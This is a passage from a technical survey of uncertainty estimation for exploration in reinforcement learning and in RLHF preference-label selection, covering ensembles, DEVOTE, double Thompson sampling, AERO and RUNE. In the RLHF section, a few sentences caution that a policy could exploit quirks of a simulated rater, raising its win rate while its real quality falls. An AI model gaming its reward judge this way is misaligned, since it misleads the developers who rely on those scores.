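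A second test used a pole hanging from a cart. The agent earned a reward only for balancing the pole upright near the center, and it received a small penalty for moving. Only the ensemble with frozen networks learned the task. The same ensemble without them never earned a positive reward, and neither did DQN with ε-greedy exploration. The agent settled on standing still when the frozen outputs were too small, and it took longer to cancel them when they were larger than necessary.

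### The epistemic index

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives a general form that covers both ensembles and networks with noisy weights. An epistemic neural network takes the ordinary input x and a random input z, called the epistemic index, and its output f(x, z) varies with z where the network is uncertain. In an ensemble, z is the number of a member, and all members are equally likely. In a network with noisy weights, z holds the random numbers that perturb the weights.

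Using the same z for several predictions preserves information that separate predictions lose. For both the fair coin and the untossed coin described earlier, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. But the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the untossed coin, if every bias is equally likely. An ordinary network that multiplies its separate predictions gives 1/4 for both. An epistemic network can treat z as the bias, multiply the predictions for each z and then average the results, which gives 1/3 for the untossed coin. Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that a model can predict single outcomes well but lead to decisions no better than random guesses, while accurate joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

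The general form also allows designs that need less computation. An epinet is a small network that takes z and a large network's features as input and adds its output to that network's prediction. Part of the epinet is also frozen. To get another draw, the agent reruns only the epinet. On ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, a model with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the model's accuracy on single images. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) uses an epinet with Thompson sampling to recommend new content.

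### How many members are enough

Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer because each one adds the cost of a full network. A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of its own uncertainty. If σ² is the true variance of the predictions, the variance measured from M + 1 members follows

(σ²/M) × χ²(M)

where χ²(M) is a chi-squared random variable with M degrees of freedom. The typical relative error is √(2/M). With three members, there is a 22% chance that the measured standard deviation is less than half the true one. With ten, the chance is about 1%.

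A Thompson sampling agent with few members has a further problem, because it never tries an arm that no member prefers. The table shows how often this happens for arm B in the earlier example, which has a 37% chance of being best at first and an 8% chance after 35 further pulls:

| Members | Typical error in the variance | No member prefers B at 37% | No member prefers B at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
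| 3 | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| 10 | 47% | 1% | 43% |
| 20 | 32% | 0.01% | 19% |
| 100 | 14% | almost never | 0.02% |

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) tests ensembles of different sizes on a task where an agent learns from stored data how to reach colored doors. The data contains systematic failures for some doors, and the agent can refuse the tasks it is most uncertain about. On the largest grid, an agent that refused tasks at random scored 3.39. Agents using ensembles with frozen networks scored 4.64 with 3 members, 6.09 with 15 and 6.53 with 35, so the last 20 members added much less than the 12 before them.

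Their own method replaces the ensemble with a single model and scored 6.72, about the same as the largest ensemble. It uses a frozen random network g to create an artificial reward:

r_g = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

The correct value function for the artificial reward is g. A second network learns values from this reward, and its error in recovering g measures the uncertainty. If the policy leads to states outside the data, the second network can't recover g even in the familiar states that lead to them. Plain random network distillation, which measures only how unfamiliar the current state is, scored 2.25, worse than refusing at random.

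*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random network distillation matches an ensemble trained on immediate outcomes. With K outputs, half its average squared error has the same distribution as the variance across an ensemble of K + 1 members. But both this result and the corresponding one for value functions assume infinitely wide networks, which do not learn new features during training. Real networks do, so the match is only approximate.

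An ensemble with more members, or more accurate ones, doesn't always explore better. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026), small ensembles whose members represented future rewards in different ways explored better than larger ensembles whose members shared one design. In *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Vaart, 2026), ensembles trained to match the posterior more closely didn't explore more efficiently than standard ones in every environment. Choosing the prior from data on unrelated tasks did improve performance, which suggests that the form of the prior deserves as much attention as the number of members.

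### Frozen networks that are too simple

The frozen networks can be too simple to make the members disagree where there is no data. Suppose every frozen part in the two-cluster example is a straight line. A line that falls from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.1 at x = 5 passes through 0.3 at x = 3. The trained part is 0.1 there, so the prediction is 0.4. Every other straight line also gives 0.4, so all the members agree in the middle of the gap.

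Diaz-Bone and colleagues, who developed the optimistic agent DEVOTE, found this problem in practice. They trained an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and an ensemble with standard frozen networks on three clusters of 50 points each. Both ensembles became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were poor. The frozen networks' outputs were nearly straight lines over the whole range. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that the usual prior on weights only weakly constrains a network's predictions away from its data.

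DEVOTE sets the prior on the function instead. Its frozen part is a sum of m random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) × Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The shifts bᵢ are uniformly random, and the frequencies ωᵢ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/ℓ. With many waves, the outputs at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), so the length scale ℓ sets how far away an observation reduces uncertainty. In the two-cluster example, if the data determines the reward at both clusters exactly, the posterior standard deviation at x = 3 is 0.98 for ℓ = 1 and 0.17 for ℓ = 4.

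Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested the waves on eight regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of the data along one input. The first score below is the chance that a poorly predicted point from the gap gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. The second is the correlation between uncertainty and error:

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
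| Ordinary ensemble with resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Standard frozen networks | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random waves, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Random waves, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The waves detected gaps in the data better than the ordinary ensemble did, but they predicted the size of errors less well. In this test, the frozen networks and the networks that cancelled them never used the target values, so their spread reflected where the data was rather than how hard it was to fit. This may be enough for exploration, but an agent that uses uncertainty to avoid mistakes also needs that uncertainty to predict the size of its errors.

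### Frozen outputs that leak into the reward

Value learning adds another problem because the frozen network appears in both the prediction and its target. Moving both frozen terms to one side shows that the trainable network learns from an altered reward:

r̃ = r + γg(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

Suppose the real reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and g is −0.5 now and 0.8 at the next step. The altered reward is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.5 ≈ 1.29. If the network learned perfectly, the amounts added to the reward would sum to −g(s, a, z) over the rest of the task and cancel the frozen part. In practice, the network makes errors in fitting them, and bootstrapping spreads those errors to other states. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* uses the same amounts with the sign reversed as an artificial reward, but keeps that reward in a separate model so it can't affect the real one.

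DEVOTE also separates the two, using three networks with their own targets:

- The base network b learns the real value from r + γb(s′, a′).
- The corrector c learns to cancel the frozen part, so its target is −g(s, a, z).
- The propagation network q learns the uncertainty ahead from γ(g + c + q)(s′, a′, z).

The full value is b + q + c + g. In familiar states, c + g is close to zero. In principle, if the networks are flexible enough, the best solution for the separate targets is also the best solution for the original one.

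To test this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues fixed a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole and compared each network's value estimates with simulated returns. Networks trained with separate targets were better at detecting unfamiliar states and tracking errors at every length scale. On a simulated running robot, they were better on both measures only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Networks trained with the original loss clearly overestimated values at small length scales. Both methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the unfamiliar regions.

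For exploration, DEVOTE replaces g + c with its absolute value. Without discounting, values of 0.3 and −0.3 at two successive steps add up to zero, while their absolute values add up to 0.6. Using absolute values made exploration more effective, but the total is no longer the spread of a distribution over values. It can also overstate uncertainty along a chain of small unknowns, as summed bonuses do.

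The corrector's target contains no reward, so an arm with steady rewards and one with highly variable rewards would lose novelty at about the same rate, even though the variable arm needs more exploration. DEVOTE therefore measures how unfamiliar an action is. Unfamiliarity matches epistemic uncertainty best when rewards have little noise.

### Networks that stop adapting

As the corrector cancels the frozen part in visited states, the remaining novelty shifts to other states. The propagation network and the exploring policy must keep adapting to this shift, but networks trained for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. One sign is a growing share of dormant neurons, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues define as those with an average activation of at most 5% of their layer's average.

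They tested this in a U-shaped maze without rewards, where the agent had to explore one corridor and then move on to the other. The share of dormant neurons grew during training, and the agent stalled with part of the maze still unexplored. Their remedy is a soft reset, which mixes the current weights θ with new random weights θ₀ at fixed intervals:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

With λ = 0.5, each reset keeps half of every old weight. DEVOTE resets only the propagation network and the exploring policy, so the base network keeps what it has learned about the task. Stronger resets led to better coverage of the maze. A moderate reset brought the share of dormant neurons close to zero, but the agent still explored too little, so that share alone isn't enough to judge whether a reset is strong enough.

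### What each remedy contributed

Diaz-Bone and colleagues then tested the complete agent on five tasks, with five runs per method, and removed one component at a time on the three tasks without rewards:

| Task | Steps | Length scale ℓ | DEVOTE's result | Effect of the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-by-50 grid, no reward | 500,000 | 1 | Matched the best alternative | Random waves mattered less |
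| Spiral maze, no reward | 5 million | 1 | Highest coverage | Soft resets mattered most |
| Running robot, no reward | 5 million | 7.5 | Highest coverage | Random waves and separate targets mattered most |
| Ant behind a wall | 40 million | 7.5 | Highest return | Not tested |
| Robot arm placing an object | 40 million | 1 | Highest return | Not tested |

Separate targets improved coverage on all three tasks without rewards. The waves mattered less on the grid because every cell has its own input, so almost any random network can distinguish the cells.

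The most consistent alternative on those three tasks learned a model of the environment and explored where that model's predictions were uncertain. It beat the entropy bonus on all three but did worse than DEVOTE in the maze and with the running robot. Random network distillation was the only alternative that got the ant to its goal, but with the robot arm it covered fewer object positions than the entropy bonus did.

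These results are good evidence that the three repairs work together, but the comparison favors DEVOTE somewhat. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose DEVOTE's length scale for each task after preliminary runs with four values, and a poor choice considerably reduced coverage in the maze and with the running robot. On a physical robot, those runs would add to the number of trials needed. The Thompson sampling agent in the comparison used standard frozen networks, so the results don't show whether optimism would still do better if both agents had the same repairs. The tasks also used positions and velocities as inputs, for which distance is a reasonable measure of similarity, but it usually isn't for images.

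### Comparing the ways to produce uncertainty

Many of the failures below are easy to miss in a reward curve. The builder can look for them by recording the spread at the same few inputs throughout training, including a familiar input, one in a gap between clusters, and one far from all the data.

| Method | What sets the spread | Compute cost | Known failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
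| Perturbed rewards with a full refit | Noise size, random starting guess and amount of data | One refit per draw | The right noise size differs widely between tasks | The spread shrinks with visits but stays much wider or narrower than the actual errors |
| New reward noise at every update | Noise schedule and step size | Almost none | The noise ignores how often the agent has visited a state | The spread is similar after ten visits and ten thousand |
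| Learned weight noise without a prior | Number of updates, step size and prediction errors | Twice the parameters in the noisy layers | Training removes the noise even without new data | The noise scale σ keeps falling while the dataset stays the same |
| Learned weight noise with a prior | Prior, payout noise and weight of the divergence | About the same as without a prior | Independent noise on each weight hides gaps | The spread is small for untried combinations of familiar features |
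| Ensemble with frozen networks | Size and shape of the frozen outputs, and each member's data | One full network per member, or a small added network for an epinet | Members agree between clusters, and frozen outputs leak into value targets | The spread is near zero at the gap input, or starting values stay above actual returns |
| DEVOTE | Length scale and which states the agent has visited | Two extra value networks, a frozen network and a second policy | Networks stop adapting, and novelty fades too soon when payouts are noisy | Coverage stops growing while novelty remains elsewhere, or the spread vanishes while average payouts still shift |

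## Exploring with an uncertain reward model in language model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these picks, and the language model, which is the policy, learns to write responses that score highly. In the simplest version, each prompt is a bandit problem in which every possible response is an arm.

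The agent learns only which of two responses a rater preferred, not how much reward each one earned, so it explores by choosing which pair to show the rater. Raters are slow and expensive, so researchers judge an exploration method by how many preference labels it needs to reach a given quality.

### From rewards to choices

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers response Y to response Y′ is

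p = e^r(Y) / (e^r(Y) + e^r(Y′))

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In an ensemble, each member gives its own p, and the spread of these values shows how far the members disagree about the choice. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The responses include "Positive", "Positive sentiment" and "Neutral". Suppose five members give them these invented rewards:

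| Member | "Positive" | "Positive sentiment" | "Neutral" | p that "Positive" beats "Positive sentiment" | p that "Positive" beats "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The standard deviation of p is 0.02 for the two wordings of the same answer and 0.28 for "Positive" against "Neutral". The members' rewards for "Positive" range from −0.5 to 1.2, but this disagreement cancels out when the other response means the same thing. A rater would choose between the two wordings almost at random, which would teach the agent very little. A choice between "Positive" and "Neutral" would show which members are wrong.

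A reward model with a single output can't make this distinction. The average p is 0.50 for the two wordings and 0.54 for "Positive" against "Neutral", so both look like near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Near-ties take more labels to settle than clear cases, but applying that rule to the average predictions here would select the two wordings.

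### Double Thompson sampling

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that choosing pairs this way can greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. It compared two rules that use an ensemble. Infomax shows the rater the pair with the highest variance in p. Double Thompson sampling draws one member at random and picks the response that member scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. After 30 failed draws, it picks the second response at random.

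In the example, members 1 and 4 rank "Positive" first, members 2 and 3 rank "Neutral" first, and member 5 ranks "Positive sentiment" first. Infomax always selects the pair "Positive" and "Neutral". Double Thompson sampling selects that pair 53% of the time, but it wastes some labels by selecting the two wordings of "Positive" 23% of the time. If the responses also included two terrible ones, and the members' rankings of those two differed even more, infomax would select them. Double Thompson sampling would almost never do so, because no member ranks either one first.

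The experiment used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, which stayed fixed throughout. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the agent picked two to show the rater. The agent's ensemble had ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater, and it correctly predicted 75.5% of human choices on a helpfulness test set. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by how often the simulated rater preferred the agent's highest-scoring response out of 100 to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

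Double Thompson sampling matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. It also beat the best rule that doesn't use uncertainty, which favors responses with high predicted rewards. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help find good responses, as with the two terrible responses above.

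A single reward model predicted individual choices about as well as the ensemble did, but the ensemble was much better at predicting two choices jointly, which tests whether a model separates randomness in the choices from uncertainty that more data could reduce. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred a certain response 57.5% of the time, but both agents at one point predicted less than 50%. The ensemble's range of two standard deviations still extended above 50%, so its agent continued to treat the preference as uncertain and eventually corrected the error, while the agent without uncertainty didn't recover.

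### Training the language model at the same time

The 2024 experiment improved only the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind team that includes some of the same researchers also trained the policy, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, on topics from coding to summarization, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

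The reward model has one main output, the point estimate, and an ensemble of 100 members, each with a frozen random part of the kind described in the previous section. Together they add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the agent computes p for all 120 possible pairs under each of the 100 members and picks the pair with the highest variance.
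3. The simulated rater chooses between the two responses in each picked pair.
4. The agent updates the point estimate and every member on the 64 choices. Only the point estimate's update changes the large network they share.
5. The agent updates the policy, using the point estimate as the reward model.

The selection rule in step 2 is infomax. The method uses uncertainty only to choose the questions, so in step 5 the policy gets neither a bonus nor a penalty for responses the members disagree about.

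The policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response Y in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the point estimate's probability that Y beats another response, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. A further term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. The update uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0, the better response gets a signal of 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. If ε is 0.01, the signals are 0.21 and −0.19, so the update slightly favors text the policy already writes.

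Without the nudge, the policy's performance eventually collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to a saved version avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

Each label also produces more than one training signal for the policy. For each labeled prompt, the agent trains the policy on the labeled pair and on the pair of responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then trains on two pairs for each of 64 new prompts, without asking the rater for labels. Counting both orders of each pair, 64 labels produce 512 training signals.

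With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy performed as well as one trained with ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000 labels. Performance here is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the policy's response to the starting model's.

### How much of the gain comes from exploration

The tenfold gain combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | How the agent picks the pair | Nudge |
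|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | At random | No |
| Periodic | Retrained from the start after every 25,600 labels | At random | No |
| Online | Updated after every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses | Yes |
| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 labels | Most disputed pair among 16 responses | Yes |

The difference in results between the offline and online algorithms includes the effects of fresh responses, continuous updating and the nudge. Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms measures the effect of exploration. The information-directed algorithm also replaces the reward model's simple output layer with a small network, but that change didn't help the other algorithms.

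All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains. But they show the win rates only as curves and give a number only for the total gain, so someone who already trains online shouldn't expect another factor of ten from adding an ensemble. The 2024 experiment isolates the effect of exploration better because it kept the language model fixed and used no nudge. Its tenfold saving came from choosing better pairs, although the task was easier because the agent only had to pick from 100 responses.

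Both studies used simulated raters, and in each the same simulator supplied the labels and scored the results. If a policy learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, its win rate would rise even if people didn't like its responses any better.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, meaning that their method would match offline training on a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after n labels with

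w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

using separate values of a and b for each algorithm. With 200,000 training prompts, the projection goes five times beyond the data for their method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training.

Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n labels of the new method grows as a power of n. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiment, all the curves seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The projection makes it plausible that the advantage grows with more data, but the figure of 1,000 is very uncertain.

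### Optimism about the wrong comparison

Optimism can fail badly when the feedback is a comparison. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this for VPO, a method that prefers reward functions under which the best policy would greatly outperform a fixed baseline policy. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

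Suppose the baseline always gives response A, and the first comparisons happen not to include A. The data then don't show how B and C compare with A, so optimism raises the estimated reward of at least one of them well above A's. The new policy therefore produces almost only B and C. VPO draws both responses from this policy, so it compares B with C, which never reduces the uncertainty about how either compares with A.

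Li and Yan prove that this happens with probability at least 16% and lasts for about ½e^(R/β) rounds. R is the largest possible reward, and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With R = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 240 million for β = 0.05.

The obvious fix of comparing each new response with one from the starting model fails if the starting model is poor. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two better responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Both would beat the poor response more than 99.9% of the time, so thousands of labels would barely show which of the two is better. In a direct comparison between them, the better one would win 88% of the time.

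Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measure optimism against the latest policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. They prove that regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is the square root of T when β is 0 and T^0.67 when β is 1. Earlier methods guaranteed square-root growth for any β, but with constants that grow exponentially in R/β. The new proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, so it supports the principle more than any particular algorithm for language models.

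Information-directed selection partly avoids VPO's mistake because it measures disagreement about the pair it will show. Once the members agreed on B against C, it would move on to A. But it can only choose from the 16 responses the policy has written for that prompt. A response the policy writes 1% of the time appears in only 15% of these sets, and one it writes 0.01% of the time appears in fewer than 0.2%.

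### Pairs that also serve as training data

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labeled pairs. The choice of pairs then also determines what the policy learns from, and a pair that reduces uncertainty about rewards may still be a poor training example.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this with responses from 30 language models, an ensemble to estimate rewards, and a large language model as the rater. They used the labeled pairs to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters and, separately, to train a new reward model. These are the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

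| How the method picks the pair | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random pairs for fine-tuning, and infomax was no better than random pairs for the reward model.

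The last two methods are new. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best response under one draw from the ensemble and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, using an optimistic estimate for one response and a pessimistic estimate for the other. Both select pairs with a clear difference in quality, while double Thompson sampling often compares two strong responses that are too similar for the policy to learn much from them. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new methods beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

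This conflicts with the DeepMind results less than it seems to. In the 2026 DeepMind algorithm, labels mainly serve to improve the reward model, which then supplies the policy with high-contrast pairs. With DPO, the same labeled pairs must both teach preferences and provide that contrast. The poor result of double Thompson sampling for reward models is harder to reconcile with the 2024 study. The results may differ because the 2024 study tested whether the reward model could find the best of many responses from one language model, the task double Thompson sampling concentrates on. Melikidze and colleagues used a general benchmark, where wider coverage probably helps more.

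In another negative result, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing pairs at random with an active method in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters. The active method did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. But this is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than the title suggests. The method has no ensemble, and instead picks prompts for which the policy's responses vary a lot, then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Varied responses don't necessarily indicate epistemic uncertainty, since a prompt for a poem produces them however much the agent knows about what raters like.

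Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of the active method. When they trained a two-billion-parameter model to be harmless, random selection sometimes destroyed its general abilities. With one judge, random selection lowered the model's score on standard tests by 9.6 points on average, though the drop varied widely between runs. The active method left the score almost unchanged. They also found that win rates with a weak judge could exceed 90% while test scores fell by more than 10 points, so there is reason to distrust any study that reports only a simulated win rate.

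### Choosing which prompts need a rater

The methods so far query the rater about every prompt, including those on which the ensemble already agrees. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) queries the rater only about prompts on which the ensemble disagrees. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each ensemble member picks the response it scores highest. The agent measures disagreement by the entropy of these picks, which is zero if all the members pick the same response. In the five-member example, the picks split two, two and one, for an entropy of 1.05. The agent separates high from low disagreement using a threshold that it recalculates for each batch.

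Prompts with high ensemble disagreement go to the rater. For the others, the ensemble labels the response pair it is most confident about. These synthetic labels train only the policy, because training the reward model on its own labels would make it more confident without any new evidence.

AERO also drops pairs for which the individual members predict a p close to 0.5. It averages the entropy of each member's p and removes pairs that average above 0.6, where the maximum is 0.69. In the example, AERO removes the two wordings, which score 0.69. It keeps "Positive" against "Neutral", which scores 0.52 because most members predict a p well away from 0.5, even though they disagree. This separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without a second network.

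Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble and some synthetic labels but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement. The percentages are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test with a separate automated judge, after correcting for response length:

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% with 64,000 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 | 11.7% with 27,300 |
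| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% with 64,000 | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% with 38,400 | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA for about the same quality or slightly better. This saving is much smaller than tenfold because SEA already explores. To check that disagreement was responsible for the saving, Singhal and colleagues also sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random. On the smaller Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every label count, which is good evidence that ensemble disagreement identifies useful prompts.

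Removing the filter for near-ties made little difference, but the simulated rater always gave the same answer to the same pair, so there was no rater noise for the filter to protect against. The filter may matter more with real people, who disagree with each other.

### Rewarding disagreement in robot control

A language model can produce unfamiliar responses just by sampling more text, but a robot has to act differently, often for many steps, before a rater can see a new kind of behavior. Choosing which existing clips to show raters is therefore not enough, and the robot's policy has to explore.

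RUNE, from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adds the disagreement to the policy's reward:

total reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

The method uses three reward models trained on choices between short clips of behavior. If they predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The exploration bonus is the standard deviation multiplied by a weight β, which starts at 0.05, so the bonus here is 0.012. Because predictions lie between −1 and 1, the bonus can't exceed about 0.05. It can still influence the policy early in training, when the average predictions differ little between actions.

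The weight β also shrinks exponentially during training, so the bonus fades both as the reward models come to agree and as time passes. As with noise on a schedule, a situation that the robot first reaches late in training gets too small a bonus.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to two existing algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, and tested it on simulated robot arms. These are some of the final success rates, averaged over five runs:

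| Task | Algorithm | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | PEBBLE | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | PEBBLE | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Unlocking a door | PEBBLE | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Pressing a button | PrefPPO | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

RUNE also learned faster than methods that gave bonuses for visiting new states or for prediction errors, and its learned rewards were closer to the true ones. The results favor RUNE on nearly every task, but the gains on individual tasks are uncertain. In the door-closing task, one failed run out of five could account for a 20-point difference. The raters were again simulated and never made mistakes.

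The three reward models differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Liang and colleagues found that five or seven models worked no better than three, but didn't test whether frozen random parts would help.

### Policies that cover several possible rewards

Ordinary training tends to reduce the variety of a policy's responses, which also reduces what the agent can ask about. The standard remedy, an entropy bonus, gives some probability even to bad responses. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy should be varied to the extent that its reward is uncertain. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with a distribution over reward functions and maximizes

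the average over reward functions R of the highest R(Yᵢ) among n sampled responses

Suppose a user wants either a short answer or a long one, with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for the right kind and 0 otherwise. Under the usual objective, every mix of short and long answers has an average reward of 0.5, so the policy can settle on one kind without losing reward. With n = 2, always giving short answers still scores 0.5, but an even mix scores 0.75, because the two samples include the right kind three times out of four.

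If there is an 80% chance that the user wants a short answer, the best policy for n = 2 gives short answers 80% of the time, as a Thompson sampler would. With n = 4, the share falls to 61%, because a larger set has more room for the less likely kind of answer. With more than two possible answers, the shares don't match the probabilities exactly even for n = 2, and the best policy may leave out the least likely answers.

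GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on mathematics problems with eight automated judges, of which only six, three or one had the right answer, depending on the experiment. The policy had no information about which judges were right. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training on the average reward. It also did better than two cautious alternatives, one that used the lowest of the eight rewards and one that subtracted their standard deviation from the average.

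However, the builder has to supply the distribution over reward functions. In these experiments the judges were fixed, and the policy collected no new labels that could have shown which judges were right. In principle, the members of a reward ensemble could replace the judges. The policy would then keep writing every kind of response that some member ranks first, so the agent could still ask a rater about each kind. As the labels brought the members into agreement, the responses would become less varied.

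## Checking calibration and what errors cost

The builder has to check an agent's uncertainty against the errors the agent makes, whatever method produced that uncertainty. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports a large literature on the overall calibration of predictions, but none on the calibration of epistemic uncertainty. A builder can observe rewards but not the posterior the agent should have had, so every test of the uncertainty is indirect and misses some errors.

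### Coverage on held-out rewards

The most familiar test is to hold back some rewards, train the reward model on the rest and count how many held-out rewards fall inside the model's 90% ranges. A held-out reward includes payout noise, so the ranges have to allow for that noise as well as uncertainty about the arm's average. The variance of the predicted reward is σ² + s², where σ is the posterior standard deviation of the arm's average and s is the standard deviation of a single payout.

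This makes the test weak at checking epistemic uncertainty, which is what an exploring agent needs. Suppose s is 0.3 for a large set of arms and σ should be 0.05, but the model's estimate of σ is 0.005. The ranges are then only about 1% too narrow and cover 89.5% of held-out payouts instead of 90%. The builder would need more than 10,000 held-out payouts to detect this tenfold error in σ. Averaging repeated payouts from each arm makes the test much more sensitive. With 100 held-out payouts per arm, the noise in each average is 0.03, and the model's ranges for these averages cover 61% instead of 90%.

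A model can also pass a calibration check by giving every arm the same range. If typical errors are 0.05 for the familiar half of the arms and 0.3 for the unfamiliar half, a range of ±0.38 for every arm covers 90% of the true averages overall. It covers practically all of them for familiar arms but only 80% for unfamiliar ones.

### Whether uncertainty follows error

A builder can detect that model by checking whether its errors are larger where its uncertainty is larger. Even for a model with the exact standard deviations, the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error is well below 1, because a standard deviation describes how large an error is likely to be, and individual errors vary. For the two groups of arms above, it would be only 0.61. The correlations just under 0.2 that Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured for DEVOTE's random waves are low, but the right comparison is with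 the best attainable score on the same data.

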